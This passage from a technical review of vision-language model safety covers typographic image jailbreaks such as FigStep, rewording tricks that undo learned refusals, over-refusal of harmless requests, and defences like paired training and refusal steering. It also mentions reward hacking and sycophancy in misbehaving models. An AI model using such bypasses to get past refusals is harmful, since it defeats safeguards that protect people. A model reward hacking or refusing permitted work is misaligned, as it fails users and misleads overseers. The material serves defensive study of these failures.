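| Images swapped for random harmless ones | 0.0 | 79.2 | 38.4 | 86.4 |
| Refusals cut to one sentence | 0.0 | 70.8 | 0.0 | 76.8 |
| Refusals given arbitrary reasons | 0.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 78.4 |
| VLGuard without the ordinary examples | 0.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 60.4 |

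When random harmless images replaced VLGuard's images, the Llama-3 version of LLaVA-NeXT answered 38.4% of the FigStep requests. No other change made a real difference on that model, and no change raised the rate above 0.12% on LLaVA-1.5-13B or the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT.

The 38.4% is hard to interpret. Attacks on the same model succeeded only 0.06% of the time in MM-SafetyBench, which also puts harmful phrases in images, so the swap didn't weaken refusal of images in general. Perhaps this model needed training on refusals paired with harmful pictures before it would refuse FigStep's unusual layout. The result could also be chance variation between training runs, since Wang and colleagues give a single figure for each setting.

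The proportion of refusals in the training data had a clearer effect, as it did in Zong and colleagues' experiments. Removing the ordinary examples raised that proportion to about two thirds. The share of harmless questions answered fell most for the Mistral model, from 87.6% to 43.2%.

These experiments show what a model needs to learn to refuse, but learning to judge whether a request is harmful takes more. Every version of the training data kept some harmful material. When Wang and colleagues swapped the images, the harmful typed instructions stayed. The test also included no harmless images of text, so it couldn't have detected a change from good judgement to blanket refusal. Wang and colleagues found that the content of the replies hardly mattered, yet Liu and colleagues changed the replies and removed most of the over-refusal on FigStep's layout. Preference training probably contributed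 to that improvement too, but an experiment that counted only successful attacks couldn't have detected the improvement.

### Refusing harmless medical questions

Wang and colleagues then removed all the harmful material. They took 2,000 examples from LLaVA-Med, a set of conversations about medical images, and replaced one answer in each with the same short refusal, though none of the questions was harmful. They mixed these with 5,000 ordinary examples, so examples with a refusal made up 28.6% of the data.

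The table shows the results in per cent. The last three columns give the share of XSTest's harmful typed questions that each model refused.

| Model | FigStep success, before | FigStep success, after | Harmful typed refused, before | After medical refusals | After VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 0.2 | 75.5 | 82.0 | 96.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 99.8 | 0.0 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 97.0 |
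| Yi-VL-6B | 99.6 | 3.2 | 41.5 | 67.0 | 93.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 58.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 |

A model can therefore go from answering every FigStep picture to refusing nearly all of them, even when this training includes no harmful examples. The medical refusals helped much less than VLGuard with typed requests, but they also caused fewer refusals of harmless questions. The models still answered 89% to 91% of the harmless questions in XSTest.

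Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could already recognise harm in images. In their view, visual training had taught the models to comply whenever a request came with an image, and the medical refusals weakened that tendency. They point out that a model that could not recognise harm would have refused about 29% of all prompts, harmful or not, leaving FigStep's success rate near 70% and lowering accuracy on visual questions by 15 to 20 points. The two LLaVA-1.5 models refused almost every attack and stayed within about two points of their original accuracy on the visual benchmarks.

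The argument rules out refusals spread evenly across inputs, but FigStep differs from ordinary visual questions in more than harm. A model that had become more likely to refuse unusual inputs, such as FigStep's unfinished lists, could produce the same numbers. Wang and colleagues didn't test harmless lists in the same layout, which would show whether the model was responding to the harm or the format.

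Wang and colleagues' own checks suggest that similarity to the training questions had some effect. On MMInstruct, a collection of harmless questions about images, the two LLaVA-1.5 models refused 11.6% and 14.1%, whereas the VLGuard versions refused about 1%. They think the two models refused more often because many of the medical questions ask for a description of the image, as many MMInstruct questions do.

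Medical refusals also stopped working when they were a small share of the data. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added them to LLaVA-1.5's full visual training set. FigStep still succeeded 99.4% of the time when the refusals made up 2% of the data (about 13,000 refusals), and 99.8% when they made up 5%. Zong and colleagues had reduced FigStep's success rate to zero on the same model by mixing in VLGuard at about 0.3% of the data.

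When refusals are rare, a model can learn to refuse medical questions and still answer everything else. VLGuard's refusals apparently spread to FigStep even then, which is the best evidence that models learn something from VLGuard's content. Perhaps the refusals spread because the two share harmful topics, or because some of VLGuard's pictures contain writing.

### Shortcuts in the wording of the question

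A fine-tuned model can also learn rules from the typed words. Chen and colleagues found that more than 80% of the harmless questions in VLGuard begin with the same word, and that another word begins only harmful questions. A model can lower its training loss by using these opening words as well as the question's meaning.

Chen and colleagues tested whether models did this by rewording test questions to change the opening but keep the meaning. They gave harmful questions an opening typical of questions that get answers, and harmless ones an opening typical of questions that get refusals. They tried three rewordings of each harmful question, counting a success if any of them got a harmful answer, and one rewording of each harmless question.

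The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in per cent. NPO (negative preference optimization, which Yao and colleagues also used) and RMU are unlearning methods.

| Training | Harmful VLGuard answered | Reworded | Harmless VLGuard refused | Reworded | FigStep success | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 62 | 86 |
| VLGuard mixed in | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 | 0 | 20 |
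| VLGuard afterwards | 0.2 | 46.8 | 2.7 | 90.8 | 0 | 28 |
| Unlearning, NPO | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 | 6 | 12 |
| Unlearning, RMU | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 4 | 10 |

Small rewordings undid about half of the refusals that VLGuard had taught, and made the same models refuse nine in ten harmless questions. Allowing three attempts explains some of the rise in harmful answers, but not all of it. With a single rewording, the model with VLGuard mixed in refused 70% of the harmful questions and 92% of the harmless ones, so the way a question opened predicted the model's behaviour better than whether the question was harmful.

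Two further tests support this explanation. Rewording the harmful questions without the telltale opening had little effect. When Chen and colleagues masked the opening word in a reworded harmful question, the model became much more likely to refuse. Blurring the pictures, adding noise or changing their colours made almost no difference to any of the results.

The FigStep columns are the most relevant to rendered text, because the rewording doesn't change the harmful words in the picture. Yet with a new typed prompt, 20% to 28% of the requests got through, and up to 40% did on versions of the model trained with LoRA. The untrained model's rate also rose, from 62% to 86%, so extra attempts again account for part of the increase.

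If the VLGuard-trained models had been refusing because of what the picture said, or refusing every picture of text, they should have kept refusing. They seem to have been reacting to a combination of an unusual picture and a certain style of typed prompt. Liu and colleagues' harmless lists had both, and the models always refused them.

Chen and colleagues propose unlearning as a remedy, because it doesn't train the model to link particular inputs with a refusal. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful examples by minimising

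L = ‖ M(x) − c·v ‖²

averaged over harmful examples x. M(x) is the hidden state at a few early layers, v is a random vector and c sets its size. A further loss on harmless data keeps the model's other behaviour close to the original. Both unlearning methods held up far better under rewording, and they cost no more than about two points of accuracy on visual questions.

However, the unlearned models often didn't refuse. Chen and colleagues sorted the replies to the original harmful VLGuard questions into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant text. The model with VLGuard mixed in refused 99.8% of the questions. The NPO model refused 51.1% and gave irrelevant replies to 46.4%. The RMU model refused 4.8% and gave irrelevant replies to 94.0%.

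The RMU model rarely refused harmless questions because it rarely refused anything. It refused 4.8% of harmful questions and 1.3% of harmless ones, a harm gap of 3.5 points. It did distinguish between the two, since it still answered ordinary visual questions correctly but gave irrelevant replies to harmful ones. Such replies keep dangerous information from the user, but they are a poor substitute for refusals in an everyday assistant because they give no reason and offer no safer help.

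### The presence of an image

The crude rules described so far came from safety data that researchers added to open models. Commercial models can have one too, as some become stricter when any image is attached. The blank picture that Zhang and colleagues attached to typed requests also reduced harmful answers from some of these models. The table compares that reduction with the rise in refusals of harmless but sensitive questions from the same benchmark. All figures are percentages.

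| Model | Harmless refused, no image | Harmless refused, blank image | Harmful answered, no image | Harmful answered, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 63 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 46 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 34 | 11 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 14 | 13 |

With the blank picture, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no harmful answers, but its refusals of harmless questions rose fivefold. A test with only harmful requests would not have measured that rise, and the result would have looked like a pure improvement.

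Text in the image can add to the effect. Zhang and colleagues compared a blank strip with a strip of the same size that had a caption about a mountain landscape. The caption was unrelated to the typed question, but it raised refusal of the harmless questions by a further 28 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It changed refusal on GPT-4o mini by one point.

Adding a large blank picture to harmless questions raised the refusal rate of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B from 54% to 86%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the picture with about the same number of tokens of filler text, the rate was 54% again, so the length of the input doesn't explain the added refusals, at least on this model. Telling the three commercial models that had become stricter to ignore the picture lowered their refusal rates by only 6 to 12 points.

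Refusals of rendered text may therefore partly reflect the presence of an image. They can't reflect only that, because the blank picture didn't change how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused plainly neutral requests. The image seems to make the model accept less apparent risk. This effect is still untested for sensitive words inside the picture, since all of the requests in this study were typed.

The two-by-two test can account for this with the blank-picture control that Li and colleagues used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 10% of harmless requests when they are typed, 40% when they are typed with a blank picture, and 45% when they are rendered as an image. Attaching an image would account for 30 points of the 35-point rise, and moving the words into it for only 5. The harmless requests should include borderline ones, because a test with only requests about cakes would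 miss the effect.

### Harmless rendered requests on released models

*DUAL-Bench*, from October 2025, is the largest test that includes harmless requests rendered as images. It has 1,200 harmful instructions drawn as images and 1,200 harmless counterparts that keep the sentence structure but replace the dangerous part. The main comparison covers 18 models, none of which the researchers fine-tuned.

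Seventeen of the models refused at most 1.9% of the harmless images, while Llama 4 Scout refused 12.7%. GPT-4.1 separated harmful from harmless instructions most clearly, refusing 70.4% of the harmful ones and 0.6% of the harmless ones. Both kinds of image had the same format, so GPT-4.1 must have responded to the meaning of the words. Blanket refusal of text in images is a side effect of some safety training, and capable models don't need it to refuse harmful text. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, even an April 2024 version of GPT-4V answered none of the 50 harmful FigStep requests and refused only two of the 50 harmless ones.

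*DUAL-Bench* asks models to describe the image, and a model can describe a harmful instruction without carrying it out. GPT-5 refused only 2.8% of the harmful images, but that rate is weak evidence of how it would respond if the user wanted the instruction followed. The harmless set also leaves out ambiguous cases, which are the requests most likely to reveal whether a model becomes stricter whenever an image is present.

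The evidence for the open models that Li and colleagues tested in 2026 is only indirect, because all the pictures of text in that study contained harmful requests. Qwen3.5-9B clearly doesn't refuse every picture of text, since it answered most of the unrelated typed questions that came with one. It could still be refusing whenever a user asks it to act on text in a picture, which only a test with harmless requests in the same format would show.

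## Training objectives that bring image and text representations together

Safety fine-tuning teaches a model which images to refuse, but the model often learns a cruder rule than its trainers wanted. Some researchers try to avoid most of this fine-tuning by training the model to process an image like the equivalent text. If it already refuses harmful typed requests, it might then refuse harmful images too. Others leave the model's weights unchanged. They extract a refusal signal from typed requests and add it to the model's hidden states while it runs.

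### Text-Guided Alignment

Xu and colleagues blamed the failure to refuse harmful images on a mismatch between the hidden states of images and text. Their method, Text-Guided Alignment (TGA), adds a penalty for that mismatch to the ordinary visual training that turns a language model into a vision-language model.

Each training image comes with two texts. One is a caption that LLaVA-1.5-13B writes for the image. The other is the closest match that a retrieval model, BEIT-3, finds in a collection of about 1.16 million texts, nearly all of them captions of other images. At each step, the model first processes the image's own caption, and the software stores the hidden states. The model then processes the retrieved text, the image and an instruction together. At each layer j, averaging the hidden states gives one vector for the caption (C_j), one for the image (I_j) and one for the retrieved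 text (R_j). The penalty is

L_guide = Σ_j { −cos(I_j, C_j) + log [ 1 + exp( cos(R_j, C_j) − cos(I_j, C_j) ) ] }

where cos is a similarity score that equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. The part before the plus sign falls as the image becomes more like its caption. The logarithm falls as the image becomes more like the caption than the retrieved text is, which discourages the model from simply copying the retrieved text into the image's hidden states. Suppose the retrieved text has a similarity of 0.6 to the caption at some layer. An image with a similarity of 0.4 contributes 0.40 to the loss, and one with 0.8 contributes −0.20. Training adds this penalty to the usual loss for predicting the reply.

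Xu and colleagues built a model from LLaVA's training data, with Mistral-7B as the language model. They trained the connector on 558,000 images, then the whole model on 665,000, and added no examples of refused images. They tested the model on the harmful pictures from their earlier comparison with captions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model avoided a harmful reply. All four columns use Mistral-7B, and the unlearning column shows Chakraborty and colleagues' method.

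| Content | Mistral-7B, captions | LLaVA-1.6, images | Unlearning, images | TGA, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 27.5 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 20.7 |
| Blood | 12.3 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 9.5 |
| Insulting gestures | 43.2 | 0.8 | 17.0 | 22.7 |
| Alcohol | 32.5 | 0.3 | 14.3 | 17.9 |
| Cigarettes | 22.6 | 0.2 | 10.1 | 17.3 |
| Guns | 52.5 | 2.0 | 21.4 | 30.8 |
| Knives | 45.9 | 1.2 | 18.6 | 29.4 |

TGA raised the average share of pictures that got no harmful reply from under 1% to 21%, so the finished model still replied harmfully to about four in five. Mistral avoided a harmful reply to only a third of the captions, and a method that transfers refusals can't be expected to do much better than its source. TGA reached about three fifths of Mistral's rate, which is a large share to carry over without any refused images in training.

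The model's ordinary abilities didn't suffer. It scored 71.7% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, compared with 67.9% for a version of LLaVA-1.5 that Xu and colleagues rebuilt on Mistral. The two models' scores differed by at most 0.3 points on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, and on SEED-Bench, a general visual benchmark.

Better alignment may not fully explain the refusals, because the retrieval collection included 5,000 harmful texts and the model can receive retrieved text at test time as well as in training. The model could therefore receive harmful text along with a harmful picture, and might refuse the text without understanding the picture. This probably isn't the main cause, because retrieved text did little to make the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 safer, and TGA was safer than LLaVA-1.5 even without retrieved text.

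These pictures contained no written requests, and TGA's target is a poor fit for images that do. A caption of a page of text might mention only black text on a white background. Training would then pull the image's hidden states towards that description and away from the request itself. Averaging over all the tokens could also blur the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one that shares most of its words.

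### The typed reply as a target

A rendered-text request has an exact typed equivalent, so it doesn't need a caption. A paired objective gives the model both versions and uses its own behaviour on the typed one as the target for the other. In its general form, the loss is

L = Σ_t D( p(· | y_<t, typed request), p(· | y_<t, rendered request) )

where y_<t is the reply up to token t, p gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

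KL(a‖b) = Σ_i a_i log (a_i / b_i)

which is zero when a and b are the same. The order matters. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Paths*, put the probabilities for the rendered version first, so tokens that the model is likely to write after seeing the image count most.

Suppose a reply can start in only two ways, with a refusal or with an answer. The model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time when it is typed and 20% of the time when it is rendered. The divergence is

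0.2 log (0.2 / 0.9) + 0.8 log (0.8 / 0.1) = −0.30 + 1.66 = 1.36

If training raises the refusal rate for the rendered version to 80%, the divergence falls to 0.04. The table adds two other kinds of request, again with invented numbers.

| Request | Refused, typed | Refused, rendered | Divergence | Effect of training on rendered refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, usually refused when typed | 90% | 20% | 1.36 | more |
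| Harmless | 5% | 95% | 2.65 | fewer |
| Harmful, usually answered when typed | 10% | 90% | 1.76 | fewer |

The harmless request produces the largest loss, so a model that refuses every picture of text does badly under this objective. That is an advantage over fine-tuning on safety data, where LLaVA-1.5 could reach a low loss and still refuse all 50 harmless lists in FigStep's layout. The advantage depends on including harmless requests, because training on only harmful pairs would again favour refusing everything. The main weakness is in the last row, where the model was right to refuse the rendered request but training would teach it to answer.

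### Results on general reading

Liang and colleagues gave models long documents as images to save computation. In their set-up, the images took about 2.5 times fewer tokens than the text. On VTCBench, a benchmark for this use, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.6 when the documents were text and 35.1 when they were images.

Two objectives have been tried on paired versions of a document, one typed and one rendered as an image. In on-policy distillation, the model writes a reply after seeing the image, and training reduces the divergence between the probabilities at each token given the image and those given the text. Because the model writes the reply itself, it gets corrections at the points it reaches, including after its own mistakes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model, when shown the image, to prefer the reply to the typed version over the reply to the rendered version.

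Distillation with 30,000 examples raised the score on images to 54.0, and DPO with 100,000 raised it to 53.8. Supervised training on the typed replies, also with 100,000 examples, reached only 48.4. On VTCBench, distillation closed 92% of the gap between images and text. The gains were much smaller on unfamiliar tasks. On four other benchmarks, the better of distillation and DPO closed between a fifth and just over half of the gap.

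Some of the improvement on VTCBench must also have come from practice at that kind of task. After DPO, the model scored 44.2 on the reasoning questions when they were given as images, while the original model scored 37.3 when they were given as text. Copying the original model's responses to text exactly couldn't have produced the higher score. Liang and colleagues had removed training examples that the model answered wrongly as text, so the responses it was trained towards were better than its average response.

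*Reading, Not Thinking* reports a simpler version. The researchers took Qwen3-VL-8B's own correct worked solutions to typed school maths problems and fine-tuned the model to write them when it saw the same problems as images. Accuracy on images of unseen problems rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, while accuracy on typed problems stayed at about 94%. Before training, the model's replies across all the tasks in the study averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images. So the training mostly got the model to work through problems in images, as it already did with typed ones.

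Both teams also tested which weights need to change. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, training only the language model worked as well as training it together with the image encoder, while training only the encoder reached 85.3%. Liang and colleagues got their best results by training everything. On a shorter version of their test, the score was 39.6 before training, 45.0 after training the encoder alone, 52.2 after training the language model alone, and 55.6 after training both. Most of the improvement seems to come from changing how the language model uses the encoder's output.

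The two studies pair their inputs differently. Liang and colleagues render only the document as an image and leave the user's question typed in both versions. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, the image also contains the question, so the model learns to carry out requests written in images. A model trained this way might also carry out instructions that a stranger had planted in a screenshot. For refusals, a safer design would keep the same neutral typed prompt in both versions and change only whether the text it refers to is typed or rendered.

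Neither team measured refusals. The improvement on unfamiliar reading tasks gives some reason to expect that refusals would partly carry over, but a model that reads better and reasons for longer could also write more useful answers to harmful requests. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) reports that harmful requests in images tend to succeed more often when the image's embedding, a vector that summarises its content, is close to the embedding of the same text. Legibility probably explains much of this, since a model can't carry out a request that it can't read. Even so, bringing image and text representations closer together doesn't guarantee more refusals.

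### Consistency training against typed attacks

Paired training has been tested directly on refusals, but only with text. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired harmful requests with disguised versions, such as the same request inside a role-play. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open Gemma models. In one method, the model replies to the plain request, and supervised training teaches it to give the same reply to the disguised one.

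The other method, activation consistency training, matches hidden states instead of replies. Its loss is the average over layers ℓ and token positions t of

‖ h_θ(disguised)[ℓ, t] − h_0(plain)[ℓ, t] ‖²

where h_θ is a hidden state in the model being trained and h_0 is the corresponding one in a frozen copy of the original. The frozen copy matters because otherwise the model could lower the loss by changing how it represents the plain request. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) applies the same kind of loss to models that reason before they reply.

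Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash more resistant to disguised requests, and matching replies worked better than matching hidden states. Matching replies might also work better for images, where hidden states are harder to match. Irpan and colleagues found that matching every position made training unstable, so they matched only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. A picture of a request takes up far more positions than the same request typed, and there is no natural way to line them up. Only the words and formatting tokens after the picture could be matched in the same way.

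Irpan and colleagues also point out that a fixed set of written refusals goes out of date when a developer changes its policy. With paired training, the developer can update how the model responds to typed requests and generate new targets from those responses. They note that consistency training makes existing good behaviour more robust but doesn't teach the model new good behaviour.

### Steering with refusal directions from text

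Two studies from 2026 add a refusal signal at run time without changing the model's weights. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, the study that needs less data, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) give the model 100 harmful and 100 harmless typed prompts, then keep the harmful ones it refuses and the harmless ones it answers. As in *V-DEAL*, the refusal direction d for each layer is the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, scaled to length 1.

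Their early experiments amplified the part of a picture's hidden state that already lay along d. This made models refuse harmful pictures more often than harmless ones at most layers, so the direction carries over from text to images. But it also caused many mistakes, and at one layer of Gemma 3 the model refused 96.4% of harmless pictures. The hidden states pointed towards refusal whatever the pictures showed, much as a blank picture made some commercial models stricter in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

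D'Incà and colleagues corrected for this by averaging the hidden states of 128 images of random colours, which have no meaning, and subtracting that average. If m is the average and h is the hidden state for a new input, the full method, MARS, works out to

h′ = h + r·d if (h − m)·d > 0, and h′ = h otherwise

so it changes only inputs that lean towards refusal after the correction. The step size r is the distance from h − m to the nearer of the two typed averages, the refused or the answered, once those are centred too. MARS does this at a single layer, which the researchers choose using text and the coloured images.

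The table shows refusal rates in per cent. HADES pairs harmful pictures that contain some writing with typed prompts, which were neutral in this test. The last column is for harmless pictures that the models were asked to caption. Without MARS, they refused at most 0.5% of these.

| Model | HADES | HADES with MARS | MM-SafetyBench | MM-SafetyBench with MARS | Harmless pictures with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
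| Gemma 3 4B | 17.9 | 59.2 | 23.7 | 32.5 | 1.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 17.2 | 95.8 | 39.8 | 81.3 | 7.3 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 16.7 | 88.3 | 26.3 | 55.9 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 62.0 | 98.3 | 46.3 | 85.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 65.3 | 99.5 | 45.2 | 76.9 | 0.6 |

(For Molmo2 on HADES, the paper also gives a figure of 92.0%.)

The gains are large for a method that uses no harmful images. The correction is essential because without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the harmless pictures. The method had a negligible effect on four models' ordinary abilities. But Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, which would be a serious loss in a deployed assistant. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the drop to modest over-refusal.

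The study doesn't include FigStep or harmless pages of text. The coloured images remove what pictures in general have in common, but pictures of text may share something else that also points towards refusal. Testing MARS on harmless pages of text would show whether it wrongly refuses them.

Xiao and colleagues did test FigStep in September 2026. Their method, SRT, also adds one vector to the hidden states, but finding the vector takes images and some training. They take the average hidden state for harmful typed requests that the model refuses and subtract the average for risky combinations of image and text that it answers. They compute this difference at many layers and choose the layer whose difference most increases refusal of risky inputs compared with harmless ones. That layer is usually just before the layers that carry out the refusal. They interpret the vector as making the model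 more aware of risk, rather than simply making it refuse.

Training then adjusts the vector while the model stays frozen. One part of the loss preserves the vector's effect on risky inputs, and another reduces its effect on harmless ones, partly by penalizing the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the vector. The training data consist of 217 ordinary visual questions and 300 risky examples from VLSBench, which pairs harmful pictures with innocent-looking questions. Training takes about half an hour on four A100 GPUs.

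The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The MM-SafetyBench images combine a generated scene with a written phrase.

| Model | FigStep | FigStep with SRT | MM-SafetyBench | MM-SafetyBench with SRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.6 | 8.2 | 43.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20.2 | 1.8 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.8 | 1.0 | 68.7 | 20.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 22.8 | 0.4 | – | – |
| InternVL2-8B | 43.0 | 19.6 | 69.6 | 44.6 |
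| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.8 | 1.4 | 77.9 | 34.6 |

None of the vectors' training examples came from FigStep, so the effect carried over to a new kind of picture. When the researchers replaced VLSBench with a different set of risky combinations, FigStep's success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B was 9.2%, close to the original 8.2%. The FigStep figures count only replies that fully complied with the request, so they may leave out partial answers.

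SRT did less well on a HoliSafe set that pairs harmful pictures with safe typed questions. With SRT, Qwen3-VL-8B still failed to refuse 64.5% of these, down from 92.5%, and LLaVA-OneVision failed to refuse 90.7%. The scoring relied on refusal phrases, so some replies counted as failures may have been safe. Still, the contrast with FigStep fits the finding by Li and colleagues that written words trigger refusals learned from text more readily than scenes do.

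The adjustment seems to limit the harm to other abilities. On Gemma-3-12B, the unadjusted vector stopped FigStep completely but lowered the MM-Vet score from 62.8 to 56.0. With the adjusted vector, the score was 62.3. MM-Vet is a weak test here because its 217 questions were also the harmless training examples, but scores on two other visual benchmarks fell by only about 1% or less on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B. As with MARS, the evaluation includes no harmless requests written in images. FigStep succeeded only 1.0% of the time on Gemma-3-12B, so the model can have fully answered very few of FigStep's advice questions.

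Xiao and colleagues also ran ShiftDC, an earlier run-time method whose approach is closer to TGA's. It estimates how an image shifts the hidden states away from those of a text-only version of the input, then removes the part of the shift that affects safety. With ShiftDC, FigStep's success rate fell only from 28.6% to 22.8% on Qwen3-VL-8B, and it rose from 42.8% to 54.2% on LLaVA-OneVision. Undoing an image's effect on the hidden states therefore isn't a reliable way to restore refusal.

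### Misread text and unsound refusals

Each of these methods depends on the model reading the picture well enough to tell harmful text from harmless text. Recent models can often do this when the print is clear. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, could read the maths problems in images but had trouble using what it read. It solved only 30.7% of them directly, but 94.8% when it first transcribed them and then solved the transcriptions as ordinary text.

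A paired objective trains a model to match replies that depend on the text in a picture, even when the model can't read that text. Suppose half of the requests are harmful and are refused 90% of the time when typed, and the other half are harmless and are refused 5% of the time. If the model can't tell the pictures apart, the best it can do under ordinary supervised training is to refuse each one with 47.5% probability. The model would then have learned another crude rule about pictures of text. Run-time steering doesn't have this problem, but MARS has nothing to amplify if the hidden state of a misread picture contains no sign of harm.

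The methods also assume that the model reliably refuses harmful typed requests. Xiao and colleagues warn that without such refusals, SRT's vector may contain no useful signal. D'Incà and colleagues tried MARS on LLaVA-1.5-13B, which refused only 33 of the 100 harmful typed prompts. MARS still raised the model's refusal rate on HADES by 32 percentage points from nearly zero, but the model failed to refuse most of the harmful pictures.

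With paired training, a developer can remove pairs where the model's reply to the typed version is wrong. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, training on unfiltered solutions instead of filtered ones lowered accuracy on images by only 1.3 points. But the model already solved about 94% of the typed problems correctly, so there was little to filter out. If a model answers a third of harmful typed requests, skipping the filter would leave many more bad replies as training targets.

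Training a model on its own behaviour can also make a fault worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 language models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. The seven included both methods Irpan and colleagues used. Several methods usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. But under every method, sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, rose more often than it fell. It fell in 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

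Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to remove behaviour that changes with the wording of a prompt and to strengthen behaviour that doesn't. Irpan and colleagues had found that their two methods reduced sycophancy, but their models hadn't been through training that made them sycophantic. None of these experiments used images. If the same pattern holds for images, paired training would help most with a model that reliably refuses a typed request but refuses less consistently when the request is in an image. A model that reliably answers certain harmful requests when they are typed would learn to answer them as reliably when they appear in an image.

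## Training a model to transcribe the text before judging the request

Qwen3-VL-8B solved three times as many maths problems in images when it first copied out the text and worked from the copy. Some researchers similarly train a model to write down what an image says or shows, judge the request, and only then answer or refuse. Writing the request down turns it into text tokens, the form in which the model learned to refuse harmful requests.

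### From image to text to verdict

Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, describe the process as three steps. If I is the image, T the transcription, S the safety judgement and R the reply, then

P(R, S, T | I) = P(R | S, T) · P(S | T) · P(T | I)

One experiment used only a prompt, with no training. A 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was instructed to transcribe the text exactly, assess it, and refuse if it was harmful. On low-resolution images of requests framed as role-play, the attack success rate fell from 67.4% to about 4%. The model refused none of 300 harmless document questions.

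The formula is idealised because the image stays in the model's input throughout. The model's judgement and reply can therefore depend directly on the image, and need not depend on the transcription.

ECSO, an earlier run-time method from 2024, has the model check its own first reply and, if the reply seems unsafe, answer again from a caption instead of the image. It helps some newer models only a little. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that ECSO lowered FigStep's success rate from 28.0% to 18.5% on Qwen3-VL-2B, but only from 15.0% to 14.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B.

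Training aims to make the steps a habit that doesn't depend on a prompt. Each example's target reply contains the transcription or description, the judgement and the final answer, in that order. The usual supervised loss then splits into three parts:

L = − log p(T | I, q) − log p(S | I, q, T) − log p(R | I, q, T, S)

where q is the typed prompt. The image and prompt are inputs, so the model isn't trained to predict them. Every token of the target counts equally, which gives the verdict little weight. If the transcription has 40 tokens, the reasoning 100 and the reply 60, a one-word verdict makes up about 0.5% of the terms in the loss.

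A developer can easily build training examples by rendering typed requests as images. The typed text is the correct transcription, and the judgement and reply can come from a model that handles the typed version well. The examples need to include harmless requests too, or the model being trained could learn to refuse after every transcription. Most published datasets instead start from existing or generated pictures and have a stronger model describe them.

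### The cost of misreading

Suppose a model reads 95% of harmful requests in images correctly and refuses 97% of those it has read. If it refuses a share m of the ones it misreads, its total refusal rate is

0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × m

The model's refusal rate for requests in images is 92.15% if it refuses none of the requests it misreads and 97.15% if it refuses them all. If it refuses 97% of the same requests when typed, the refusal gap (the typed rate minus the image rate) is between 4.85 and −0.15 points.

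A reply to misread text may be useless, so the refusal rate doesn't measure how much harmful help the model gives. The table covers three cases and assumes that the model also reads 95% of harmless requests correctly and refuses 2% of those.

| What the model does after misreading | Harmful requests refused | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 97.15% | 2.85% | 6.9% |
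| Answers its own mistaken text, harmlessly | 92.15% | 2.85% | 1.9% |
| Answers the real request, using the image | 92.15% | 7.85% | 1.9% |

Refusing whenever the text is unclear prevents the last case but more than triples refusals of harmless requests. Asking for a clearer picture would avoid both problems, provided the model notices that it can't read the text.

A general vision-language model is strongly biased toward likely wording, so it may replace an odd word with a more likely one and produce a fluent but wrong transcription. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tests for this by altering words in ordinary text, rendering the result as a document, and comparing each model's transcription with the altered version. Conventional text-recognition software has almost none of this bias, but it isn't always more accurate. On the low-resolution pictures that Song and colleagues used, a separate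 text-recognition program got 67.7% of the characters right, while the ten vision-language models got between 78% and 98%.

### The Multi-Image Safety dataset

*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) introduces the Multi-Image Safety dataset (MIS), whose training replies start by describing what the model sees. Each example has two pictures and a typed instruction that links them. One test example shows a lit candle and a burning room, and asks how to use the first to bring about the second.

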